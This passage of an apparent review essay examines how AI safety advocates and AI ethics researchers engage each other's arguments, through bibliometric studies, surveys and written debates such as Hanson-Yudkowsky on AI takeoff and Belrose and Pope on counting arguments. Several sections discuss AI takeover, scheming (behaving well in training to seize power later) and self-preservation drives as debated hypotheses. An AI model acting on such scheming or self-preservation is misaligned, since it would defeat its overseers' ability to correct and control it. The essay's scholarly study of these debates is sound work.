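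The bottom row, calculated from the paper's figures, is a total that the paper does not draw attention to. It combines the two modes in which papers discuss the other field's positions at length, which 47 ethics papers and 44 safety papers did. By this measure, the fields discuss each other's positions about equally often. However, 26 of the 47 ethics papers reject the safety field's framing, while only 6 of the 44 safety papers reject the ethics field's framing. These counts give some support to safety researchers who feel attacked, but safety researchers have no more reason than ethics researchers to feel ignored.

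A confrontational paper can still engage with the other side's arguments, though. A paper that rebuts a safety argument point by point can end up in the same mode as a polemic, because both score low on integration. A friendly paper can also discuss the other field's priorities at length without answering any objection.

### How far to trust the sorting

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's work by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 drawn at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. It was at first a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its stated reasons and changed their own score if convinced, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62.

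The authors describe this as independent verification, but only the first pair of figures comes from people who hadn't yet read the model's reasons. The later figures show that the disputed cases were arguable and that the authors often came to agree with the model.

They also reviewed every paper that the model classified as engaged, but only about 3 percent of those it classified as disengaged. Even if they had found no mistakes among the 100 disengaged papers they checked, the error rate among the rest could be as high as 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent margin of error). That would mean about 100 overlooked papers, compared with the 163 that ended up in the rare modes. Disengagement would still cover more than 92 percent of the total, so that finding is safe. The comparisons among rare modes, including the near tie between 47 and 44, are less certain because a few dozen overlooked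 papers could change them.

The word "disengagement" also suggests more than the scores can support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it to mean a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but a paper counts as disengaged if it scores low on both scales, even if its author never had reason to think about the other field.

### Mentioning and discussing

The model also recorded whether each paper referred to the other field. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never did. Safety papers therefore mention ethics research more often than ethics papers mention safety research, but most of these mentions are only a citation or a remark. Of all safety papers, 34 percent refer to ethics research but still count as disengaged, and 21 percent of ethics papers do the same with safety research.

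Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5 percent of ethics papers confront it and 4.8 percent bridge to it, so about 10 percent discuss its positions at length. For safety papers the figures are 0.9 and 5.4 percent, or about 6 percent together. Ethics researchers who bring up AI safety are more likely to argue about it than safety researchers who bring up AI ethics. Many of the safety field's extra mentions are made in passing and receive an engagement score of only 2.

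Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers in the rare modes and record what each one argued about. They did not check this coding against independent human judgment, so it deserves less trust than the sorting into modes. About 44 percent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, or 40 of these 91 high-engagement papers, discussed how to frame catastrophic risk, compared with 21 percent of the coexistence papers. Those 40 papers, about 1 percent of the collection, are the most likely to contain a direct exchange over the advocates' central claim.

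The model also recorded a paper's stance each time the paper discussed a risk or remedy. In 71 percent of cases the paper endorsed the risk as serious or the remedy as worthwhile, in 26 percent it agreed with conditions, and in only 1.4 percent it contested the risk or remedy. Even authors who write at length about the other field seldom call a specific danger overblown. They mostly argue about which concerns should come first and who should decide. This makes the exchange harder to assess, because a paper can accept every danger the other side lists and still reject its priorities.

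The two fields may also agree on some points where they seem to ignore each other. In each field, about three quarters of the papers in the rare modes discuss what safety claims and tests can establish. Ethics researchers complain that benchmarks often have no clear definition of what they measure, and safety researchers warn that a probe meant to detect truthfulness inside a model may be detecting something simpler, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. These are nearly the same criticism of AI testing, but few researchers from the two fields have developed it together. A count of references would show a gap between the fields here, even though safety advocates and ethics researchers would largely agree on this point.

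Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each paper's text into numbers that represent its meaning. They found that safety and ethics papers grew more alike over the years, and that safety papers moved toward ethics papers more than the reverse. They note that part of the recent change may come from authors using the same chatbots to polish their prose.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first posted in December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They started with about 102,000 papers, most of them from machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined people within the same community, and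 that about 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. They concluded that exchange between the fields is rare and depends on a handful of people.

Roytburg and Miller's comparisons with random data make the 5 percent figure much less damning. In their analysis of authors, the best-connected 5 percent lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the communities. The figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, and 77 percent when they instead rewired the links at random, keeping the number each author had. In any academic network a few prolific people connect everyone else, so most of this concentration would exist even if the labels meant nothing.

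Their measure of distance is more informative. It is the share of pairs of authors connected within five steps of co-authorship (a co-author of a co-author is two steps away). Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected. Random labels would have given 21.5 percent, so there is a real gap. But pairs of ethics authors were connected slightly less often, at 15 percent. Pairs of safety authors were connected most often, at 23.6 percent.

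Roytburg and Miller also classed 51 percent of authors with two or more papers as mixed, rather than purely safety or purely ethics, which makes it hard to call the two communities isolated. The two findings are compatible, since people can work on both subjects while mostly publishing with a steady group of colleagues, but together they fit a division based on habit better than one based on a barrier between the fields.

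Co-authorship is a poor guide to whether people answer each other's arguments. Opponents seldom write together, and Thorstad can criticize Carlsmith's reasoning on instrumental convergence in detail without writing a paper with him. Two colleagues may also write a dozen papers together on image recognition and never discuss whether AI is dangerous. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their network measures social and institutional separation and doesn't capture other kinds of intellectual influence, such as citations.

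### Asking the researchers

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They sorted participants by type of work instead of by camp. The types were technical, sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), governance and normative. Of the 93 people surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines.

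Participants rated four scenarios for risk (likelihood combined with severity) and for how soon the harm would arrive. They rated human extinction and biased decisions as the two highest risks, and biased decisions as the more immediate. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed about how high each risk was. The team left the ten normative researchers out of these comparisons because there were so few. If these views were typical, it would be wrong to claim that people who study present harms dismiss extinction, or that technical researchers dismiss bias.

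Bo and colleagues' sample probably isn't typical, because they recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the safety and ethics fields together. People who think the other field is a distraction are less likely to attend. Even among those who came, one interviewee said that opportunities for bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another thought the community still leaned toward safety because safety groups "have money and presence". A technical researcher saw prejudice on the safety side too, against research from traditional universities.

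The two groups disagreed more sharply about evidence. Sociotechnical researchers preferred studies with human participants by a wider margin than technical researchers did. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical one argued that careful work with ten people can teach a great deal. This suggests that each side could feel ignored even when the other is paying attention. If an ethics researcher answers a safety argument with interviews and is asked for a benchmark, the ethics researcher may conclude that nobody read the interviews, while the safety researcher may conclude that nobody supplied any evidence.

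### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Field tested the complaint that advocates make most often, that skeptics have not learned the case they reject. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts on a five-point scale that ran from "never heard of it" through "heard of it", "know a little" and "know a fair amount" to "know it well". Four came from AI safety:

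| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem: getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that becomes more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 16% | 21% |
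| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 15% | 8% |

The middle column is what remains after subtracting Field's two reported figures from 100. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his results, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. At least 37 percent knew something about it, and some of the other 63 percent had heard the name. Repeating the abstract's claim therefore understates how familiar the experts were with the concept.

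The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these terms. Field suggests that skepticism may come "more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises." Consistent with this, 15 percent of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field calls the relationship strong in his conclusion, but his own figure does not support that.

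The correlation also doesn't show which came first. Reading the safety literature may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read it, and safety researchers do both as part of their job. In a small experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but the change could have been due to chance. If skeptics were unconvinced only because they hadn't met the argument, a good summary of it might have moved them more. But a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for years of exposure, and only 87 people got past this stage.

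Although 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Some must therefore have accepted roughly the idea without being familiar with the term. On risk, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so "skeptic" is too crude a label for many of the people in this survey.

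### The same test for advocates

Field also asked about four machine-learning concepts. Safety researchers were less familiar than academics and engineers with some of them, especially Markov random fields, a way of modeling many variables that each depend on their neighbors. Overall, the respondents who worried most about AI were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

If a critic concluded from this that alarm about AI comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work, the inference would be as weak as Field's opposite one. Someone can understand why a misaligned system might seek power without knowing a particular statistical model, or have good reasons to doubt that it would without having met the phrase "instrumental convergence". Many respondents also lacked standard technical vocabulary, as 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook principle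 of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data.

The survey also included very few safety researchers. Field puts them at 9.3 percent of the sample, or about ten people if the percentage refers to all 111 respondents. His averages for their answers to the nine opinion statements are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers he contacted came through a single fellowship program in Cambridge, where he did the study. A sample this small and narrowly recruited cannot show what advocates in general know.

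Field did not test respondents on the critics' literature. He did not ask why Narayanan and Kapoor separate what a system can do from how fast people adopt it, what ethics researchers mean by recourse (a person's ability to challenge or reverse an automated decision), or why forecasters start from base rates. A fair version of the survey would include such questions and recruit advocates and critics in equal numbers. Until someone runs it, there is evidence that critics haven't done the reading but no comparable evidence about advocates, so it is unknown which group would score better.

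### Where the two sides part

Knowing an opponent's vocabulary helps only if the reply addresses the point in dispute. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Truong, Puranam and Koçak tried to identify that point by analyzing interviews about AI on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's position into a chain of premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and value judgments.

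On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Values played a larger part in their disagreements about AI's influence on human relationships, where they also differed over what counts as genuine connection. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* described the causal dispute over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Roughly, one side expects a complex system to behave as its makers designed it, and the other expects it to develop behavior that nobody planned. That version found no significant moral disagreement about existential risk.

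Field's survey points to a similar dividing line. Its respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that people may fail to control. The two studies used different methods and different people, which makes the shared result more credible. The result suggests that advocates and critics disagree about whether developers can predict and correct the systems they build. Attacks on motives, such as calling a critic callous or an advocate a misanthrope, do not address that question.

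The podcast guests were talking to Fridman and mostly not to each other, so the study can show where their reasoning diverges but not whether either side answered the other. One host chose the guests, and people talking to a friendly interviewer may leave out the premises they find least comfortable. The earlier version compared "doomers", who expect disaster, with "boomers", who expect abundance. Ethics researchers are neither, and their quarrel with safety research is partly about justice, which does involve values. An answer that would satisfy an optimist about design might therefore not address an ethics researcher's objection.

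### Papers with no reason to reply

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call 95.4 percent of papers disengaged, but it would be unreasonable to expect many of these to discuss the other field. About a fifth deal with robustness and resistance to attack, meaning techniques that keep a system working when its input is noisy or hostile, while none of the 91 high-engagement papers do. The safety collection includes 2011 work by Yasuda, Araki and Ohkura on making learning robots more robust, which appeared seven years before FAccT and AIES existed. In the other field, someone who publishes a new way to measure bias in loan decisions has no obligation to respond to Yudkowsky's arguments.

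Of the 3,536 papers with full text, 91 (2.6 percent) discussed the other field. This figure understates how often researchers respond when they have something to respond to, because the number of papers that made a claim the other field disputes is certainly well below 3,536. Nobody has counted those papers. For hypothetical totals of 1,000 and 300, the rate would be about 9 percent and 30 percent, respectively.

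Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out sociotechnical AI safety, a body of work that tries to bring social science into safety research, because its boundaries are unclear. But a reader would look there first for researchers who take both sides seriously, so leaving it out probably makes the fields look further apart than they are.

Informal writing is missing as well. The authors say their collection may not capture discussion on social media or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the websites where many safety researchers argue. Alexander's reply to Pinker and Davis's defense of steelmanning appeared online, as did much of what critics have written, including Salvaggio's essays and Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. Including these texts could raise or lower the count, because forum threads contain some of the most patient replies to critics and also a good deal of mockery that journal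 referees would reject.

Even in a bigger sample, a count gives each text the same weight, so a hundred papers that cite Thorstad in passing would outweigh one thorough answer to him. To find out whether anyone answered a particular objection, a researcher has to start from the objection and read what people wrote afterward.

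## How advocates have answered technical and philosophical critics in writing

Robin Hanson's objection to the idea of a sudden AI takeover has one of the longest written records in the dispute. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks on a blog they shared, and MIRI later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself at an increasing rate and soon far surpasses the rest of the world.

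Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that builds tools, uses them in secret to build better tools, and emerges able to dominate most industries. The engineer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. He understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson explained this by arguing that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI in a laboratory should do better than Engelbart.

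Yudkowsky replied that a few changes in the design of a mind can matter more than a large stock of knowledge. He pointed to evolution, where chimpanzee and human brains have almost the same parts, yet humans took over the planet. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build a working artificial intelligence. Hanson thought knowledge mattered more than design, and compared a mind to New York. He argued that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because New York's strength comes from the many particular things people do there.

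After some correction, Hanson and Yudkowsky both reached step 4 of the scale, replying to a version of the other's argument that the other would accept. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky as predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, and that he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had nanotechnology. The next day he listed his positions without defending them, and explained that a two-year takeoff would also support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

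Hanson and Yudkowsky reached step 5 only on small matters. When Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, Yudkowsky objected to his use of the word "unfriendly". Hanson apologized, reworded the sentence and added many of the factors Yudkowsky suggested. Neither changed his position on the main question. They debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, where the audience began 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favor and ended 33 to 32 in Hanson's. The main change was that about 20 people no longer had an opinion. The moderator called the count "highly unscientific", and Hanson attributed his win to the advantage contrarians generally have in such debates.

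Hanson then listed and answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given. He argued that humans surpassed chimpanzees by accumulating culture, which helps only once a species has enough of it, so no great change in brain design was necessary. Yudkowsky replied in 2013 with a technical report that fills about 150 pages of the book. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* also lists a 2017 post in which he applied the dispute to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

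Near the end of the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky considered three ways people justify a lasting disagreement: they think the other person's arguments are plainly flawed, that he hasn't taken their own arguments into account, or that he trusts himself too much. Yudkowsky warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Both advocates and critics now complain that the other side hasn't taken their arguments into account.

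### Karnofsky and "tool AI"

When Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, people kept asking him to evaluate the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he declined to recommend it and raised two main objections to its reasoning.

Karnofsky's first objection was that the institute's own goal was dangerous. The institute hoped to give a superhuman AI a "friendly" utility function, a formal goal in harmony with what humans want. Even if the institute proved its design safe and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

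The second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called this a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool explains the action to a person, while the agent carries it out. He thought advanced AI could, and by default would, take the form of a tool.

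Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that tool AI seems safe mostly because of how it is described in English. A system that explains plans to people has to model those people and choose explanations by some criterion, and the criterion can go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which removes the disease at no cost. Even if the designers require honest explanations, people may be unable to check them. A chess program's real reason for a move, for example, is a search through billions of positions. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve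 them.

Yudkowsky made a step 4 reply, quoting Karnofsky's own sketch of the program and going through its parts. However, he renamed the idea a "planning Oracle", although Karnofsky had carefully distinguished tools from the "Oracle" systems that the institute already discussed. He also said he would address only one of Karnofsky's subjects, so his essay doesn't answer the first objection. The clearest acknowledgment came from the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft of the criticism and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

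Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his mind, and a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how it happened. In 2012 he had noticed that few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, and had inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that these resembled his own argument about tools. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people in machine learning, he found that most were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then got a better reception than he had predicted, and he noticed no AI researcher using the tool argument against it. A 2015 conference on AI risk convinced him that the hidden counterarguments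 did not exist.

Progress in AI also weakened his second objection, more than Yudkowsky's arguments did. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made systems harder to inspect. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential, but in the same year he called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for his foundation in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and placed a larger "bet" on it than on any other cause.

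### Evolution and counting

Later critics, some of whom share the advocates' alarm, repeated Hanson's doubts about the comparison with human evolution. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in 2022 as a partial response to Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. It opens with 19 points of agreement, including that AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, then lists more than twenty disagreements, mostly without argument.

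Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right the first time it truly matters. He rejected the further claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, and accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two. He considered natural selection a weak analogy for training an AI, since trainers can shape a system deliberately, and suggested animal breeding as a better one. He expected that if the smartest friendly humans had carefully bred people for friendliness, that friendliness would persist in people with abilities well beyond those of present humans. Although Christiano is himself a safety advocate, he also made a complaint common among critics, claiming that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the strongest existing proposals for alignment.

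In the 2021 transcripts, Christiano and Yudkowsky had already discussed at length how smoothly AI would progress. Yudkowsky recorded one result there as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he suggested that another result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to the most advanced work. Recording evidence both for and against an opponent is part of what step 5 requires, though Yudkowsky did not change his mind in either case. He appears never to have answered Christiano's 2022 list of disagreements as a whole. Another writer reviewed it in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an entry in LessWrong's review of posts from 2022.

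In March 2023, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope published a long response to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone would die. Pope argued that evolution is a poor model for AI training. He thought a better one was a person's learning during life, guided by the brain's reward system, which usually leads people to care about others. In the comments, Yudkowsky said the piece was long, asked Pope which single part was strongest, and asked why he had answered a simplified talk instead of more careful writing. The last question was fair, because a podcast is easier to criticize than an essay. But Yudkowsky published no point-by-point reply, and mostly other readers argued with the details.

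In February 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose disputed a different argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Some advocates worry that an AI will scheme, meaning it will behave well in training to gain power later. One reason they give is that many possible goals would lead a system to scheme and few would make it honestly helpful, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot learn anything general. Suppose a network is trained on a thousand sums and their answers. Addition fits all of them, but so do countless functions that give wrong answers to other sums. Counting the functions would lead us to expect the network to learn one of those, yet trained networks often do learn to add.

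Hubinger replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. He argued that training favors simple programs and that a rule for addition is simpler than a long list of memorized answers, so a count that gives simple programs more weight correctly predicts that networks generalize. Whether schemers are simple is then a separate question. This is a step 4 reply because it accepts the fact about networks that Belrose and Pope relied on. Hubinger also conceded that a bare count of possible goals proves little, though he did not regard that count as the real argument. Neither side withdrew its conclusion.

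### Advocates who wrote the opposing case

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, looked for gaps in the usual argument for existential risk from AI in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). One was the assumption that a small error in an AI's values leads to disaster. Image generators learn from examples what human faces look like and seldom leave out the nose, so she suggested that an AI might learn human values about as well. She also noted that much of the case for fearing powerful AI seems to apply to corporations, which are more capable than any individual and have goals that differ from ours, yet have not destroyed us.

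Two alignment researchers, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, replied to Katja Grace's objections within weeks. In response to her point about faces, they raised the worry that an AI searching hard for the best-scoring outcome will find one that scores well only because its model of what people want is wrong, much as a search for the most face-like image may turn up something no human would recognize as a face. The reply quoted Grace's arguments and took them seriously, which puts it at step 4. Her essay and the reply are good evidence against the claim that advocates have no answer, and they also show that some advocates look for holes in their own case.

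In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023, replied to groups of people rather than to named critics. The groups include those who think human-level AI is impossible or centuries away, and those who trust AI companies to behave well. He told the first group that nobody can be certain of this, and that preparation takes years. The replies are useful to readers who hold one of these views, but without names, nobody can check whether he states the objections as the critics would. The essay may reach step 4 for some critics and step 3 for others.

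### Philosophers in print

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, which Torben Swoboda and colleagues first posted in 2025, reconstructs three popular skeptical objections, much as Grace reconstructed the advocates' case. One is the distraction argument, another is that AI is only as dangerous as the flawed humans who use it, and the third is that people will have plenty of checkpoints at which to step in before a catastrophe. Reconstruction suits these objections because they appeared in interviews and opinion pieces that left their premises unstated. As with other steelmen, though, a columnist might not recognize the reconstructed argument as her own.

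The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne published a paper on "survival stories", the ways humanity might survive AI. Technical progress might stall, governments might ban further research, developers might align the systems, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. On this view, the risk of catastrophe is the probability that all the stories fail. The journal *Philosophy of AI* printed four critical papers, and the three philosophers replied to each.

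Leonard Dung pointed out that Cappelen and colleagues had missed a story in which several superhuman AIs exist and the friendly ones restrain the others. They agreed to add it as a fifth. Dung also argued that their method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because including any missing story would lower the figure. As a hypothetical example, if each of four stories has a 60 percent chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. Adding a fifth story with an 80 percent chance of failing lowers the total to about 10 percent. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that it changed much. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons for staying away.

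The other replies conceded less. Rory Svarc had argued that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction, as rival countries show. The philosophers answered that countries deter one another because their power is comparable, and that humans might have no way to deter a vastly stronger AI. But they granted that the force of instrumental convergence is still under investigation, which is the point Thorstad presses. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that anger over lost jobs could bring about a ban on AI research. The philosophers replied that the Luddites had failed and that unrest in one country does little to restrain others, though they mentioned that New Jersey still bars drivers from pumping their own gasoline. They admitted to Kate Vredenburgh that their definition of existential risk left out a future in which people survive in lasting misery.

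This exchange reaches step 5 more clearly than any other, since readers can see which points changed the model and which did not. This is partly because the journal printed four critics and then invited the authors to respond, which left them little room to choose the easiest opponent. None of the four critics persuaded them that the danger is small.

### Paying for criticism

Funders have offered money for objections. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities and offered prizes for essays that changed them. It put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control at 15 percent, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. An essay that moved this estimate below 7 percent or above 35 percent could win $500,000, and a larger shift could win $1.5 million. FTX collapsed that November, before the foundation had paid out any of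 the main prizes, so it is unknown whether the essays would have changed its estimates.

Open Philanthropy ran a successor in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants addressed either the probability of AGI by 2043 or that of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges rewarded essays that informed their thinking, for example by clarifying a concept or presenting an unfamiliar argument, so an essay could win without changing anyone's estimate.

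Both first prizes went to essays that challenge the advocates. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon, because people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or kill them. Pope won the other first prize for an essay on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly leap ahead of its alignment, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had selected for. He argued that human abilities leapt because learning and culture work far faster than genetic evolution, and that AI training has no similar gap in speed to cause such a leap.

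Funders rarely pay critics of their own priorities, so the contest is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear from them, though not that they changed its mind. When it announced the winners, it cautioned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes liked an entry for arguing clearly for a view they rejected. It reported no change in its estimates or grants. By the scale, the prizes do not count as an answer to the criticism.

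### Who bothers to write

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher then at Oxford, have argued that the case for AI risk has had too little hostile review. People who find the argument convincing may build careers on it and write about it for years, while those who don't usually go back to other work. Suppose 100 people study the argument and 20 are convinced. If 10 of those 20 write essays but only 2 of the other 80 do, a newcomer will find ten essays in favor and two against, even though most of the people who studied the argument were unconvinced.

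Advocates' own remarks suggest that, around 2011, they lacked patient critics more than they lacked opponents. Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of a detailed criticism, and told a 2011 audience that Hanson was his strongest critic, with "no obvious second contender." He also named several AI researchers who had written that his institute was silly to pursue Friendly AI when the solution was obvious, though each had a different solution in mind.

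Karnofsky's experience is the best reply to Sempere and Garfinkel, because most of the silent experts he sought out had no objections ready. Fear of looking unserious would have silenced sympathizers as well as doubters. His evidence is thin, since it came largely from friends, his own reading and reports from a conference on AI risk, where confident skeptics would have been scarce. Still, it suggests that readers should give the published essays less weight without assuming that the unwritten ones were strong. The prizes then gave doubters a reason to write, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have now made careers of writing criticism.

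### Criticism that got no full answer

Any list of famous exchanges, including this one, is selective in the same way, because it leaves out good objections that nobody answered. People remember the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky because both of them kept writing.

Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer, never fully answered Christiano's list or Pope's response to the podcast. Other people discussed both, so these cases don't show that the community had no reply. Karnofsky's first objection, about safety proofs that nobody can test, got less attention than his more novel point about tools, which Yudkowsky answered and people still cite.

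| Exchange | Critic's central argument | Reply | Step | Stated change of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008–2013 | Progress comes from many small insights, so one AI won't race ahead | Human evolution shows that a few design changes can be decisive | 4, and 5 on details | Minor points only |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | AI can advise without acting; "friendly" AI is untestable | Advice has hidden dangers too; no reply to the second point in Yudkowsky's essay | 4 on tools | Karnofsky, by 2016, mainly for other reasons |
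| Christiano, 2022 | Researchers can learn from failures before the critical one | None in full from Yudkowsky; a later review by another writer | Not graded | None |
| Pope, 2023 | Evolution is a poor model of AI training | Yudkowsky asked for the strongest part; others argued details | 1 from Yudkowsky | None |
| Belrose and Pope, 2024 | Counting possible goals would also predict that networks can't generalize | Count simple programs more heavily | 4 | None |
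| Grace, 2022 | Small errors in values may be harmless | Hard optimization exploits small errors | 4 | None |
| Bengio, 2024 | Several objections, from unnamed groups | Uncertainty justifies preparation | 3 or 4 | None |
| Swoboda and colleagues, 2025 | Distraction, human frailty, checkpoints | Reconstruction and analysis | 3 or 4 | None |
| Cappelen and colleagues and four critics | The list of survival stories is incomplete | A fifth story added; estimate defended | 5 | Yes, to the model |

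## The exchange over AI as normal technology

Most of the critics in those exchanges attacked one part of the advocates' argument. Narayanan and Kapoor instead offered a rival account of how AI will change the world, so anyone who answers them has to dispute a theory of how technology spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay in April 2025. In it, they said they were stating a worldview and had left out point-by-point replies to counterarguments, which would have made the essay several times longer. It happened to appear two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon have systems far beyond human ability. Readers treated the two as opposites, and the two teams have debated each other repeatedly since.

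### The case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it. Individuals and firms decide to use the products. Finally, their use spreads through society, which can require new laws, new habits and reorganized workplaces. Each stage has its own speed limit, so laboratories can advance quickly while the economy changes slowly. For example, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

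In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these used simple statistics that are decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't catch. The software company Epic offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

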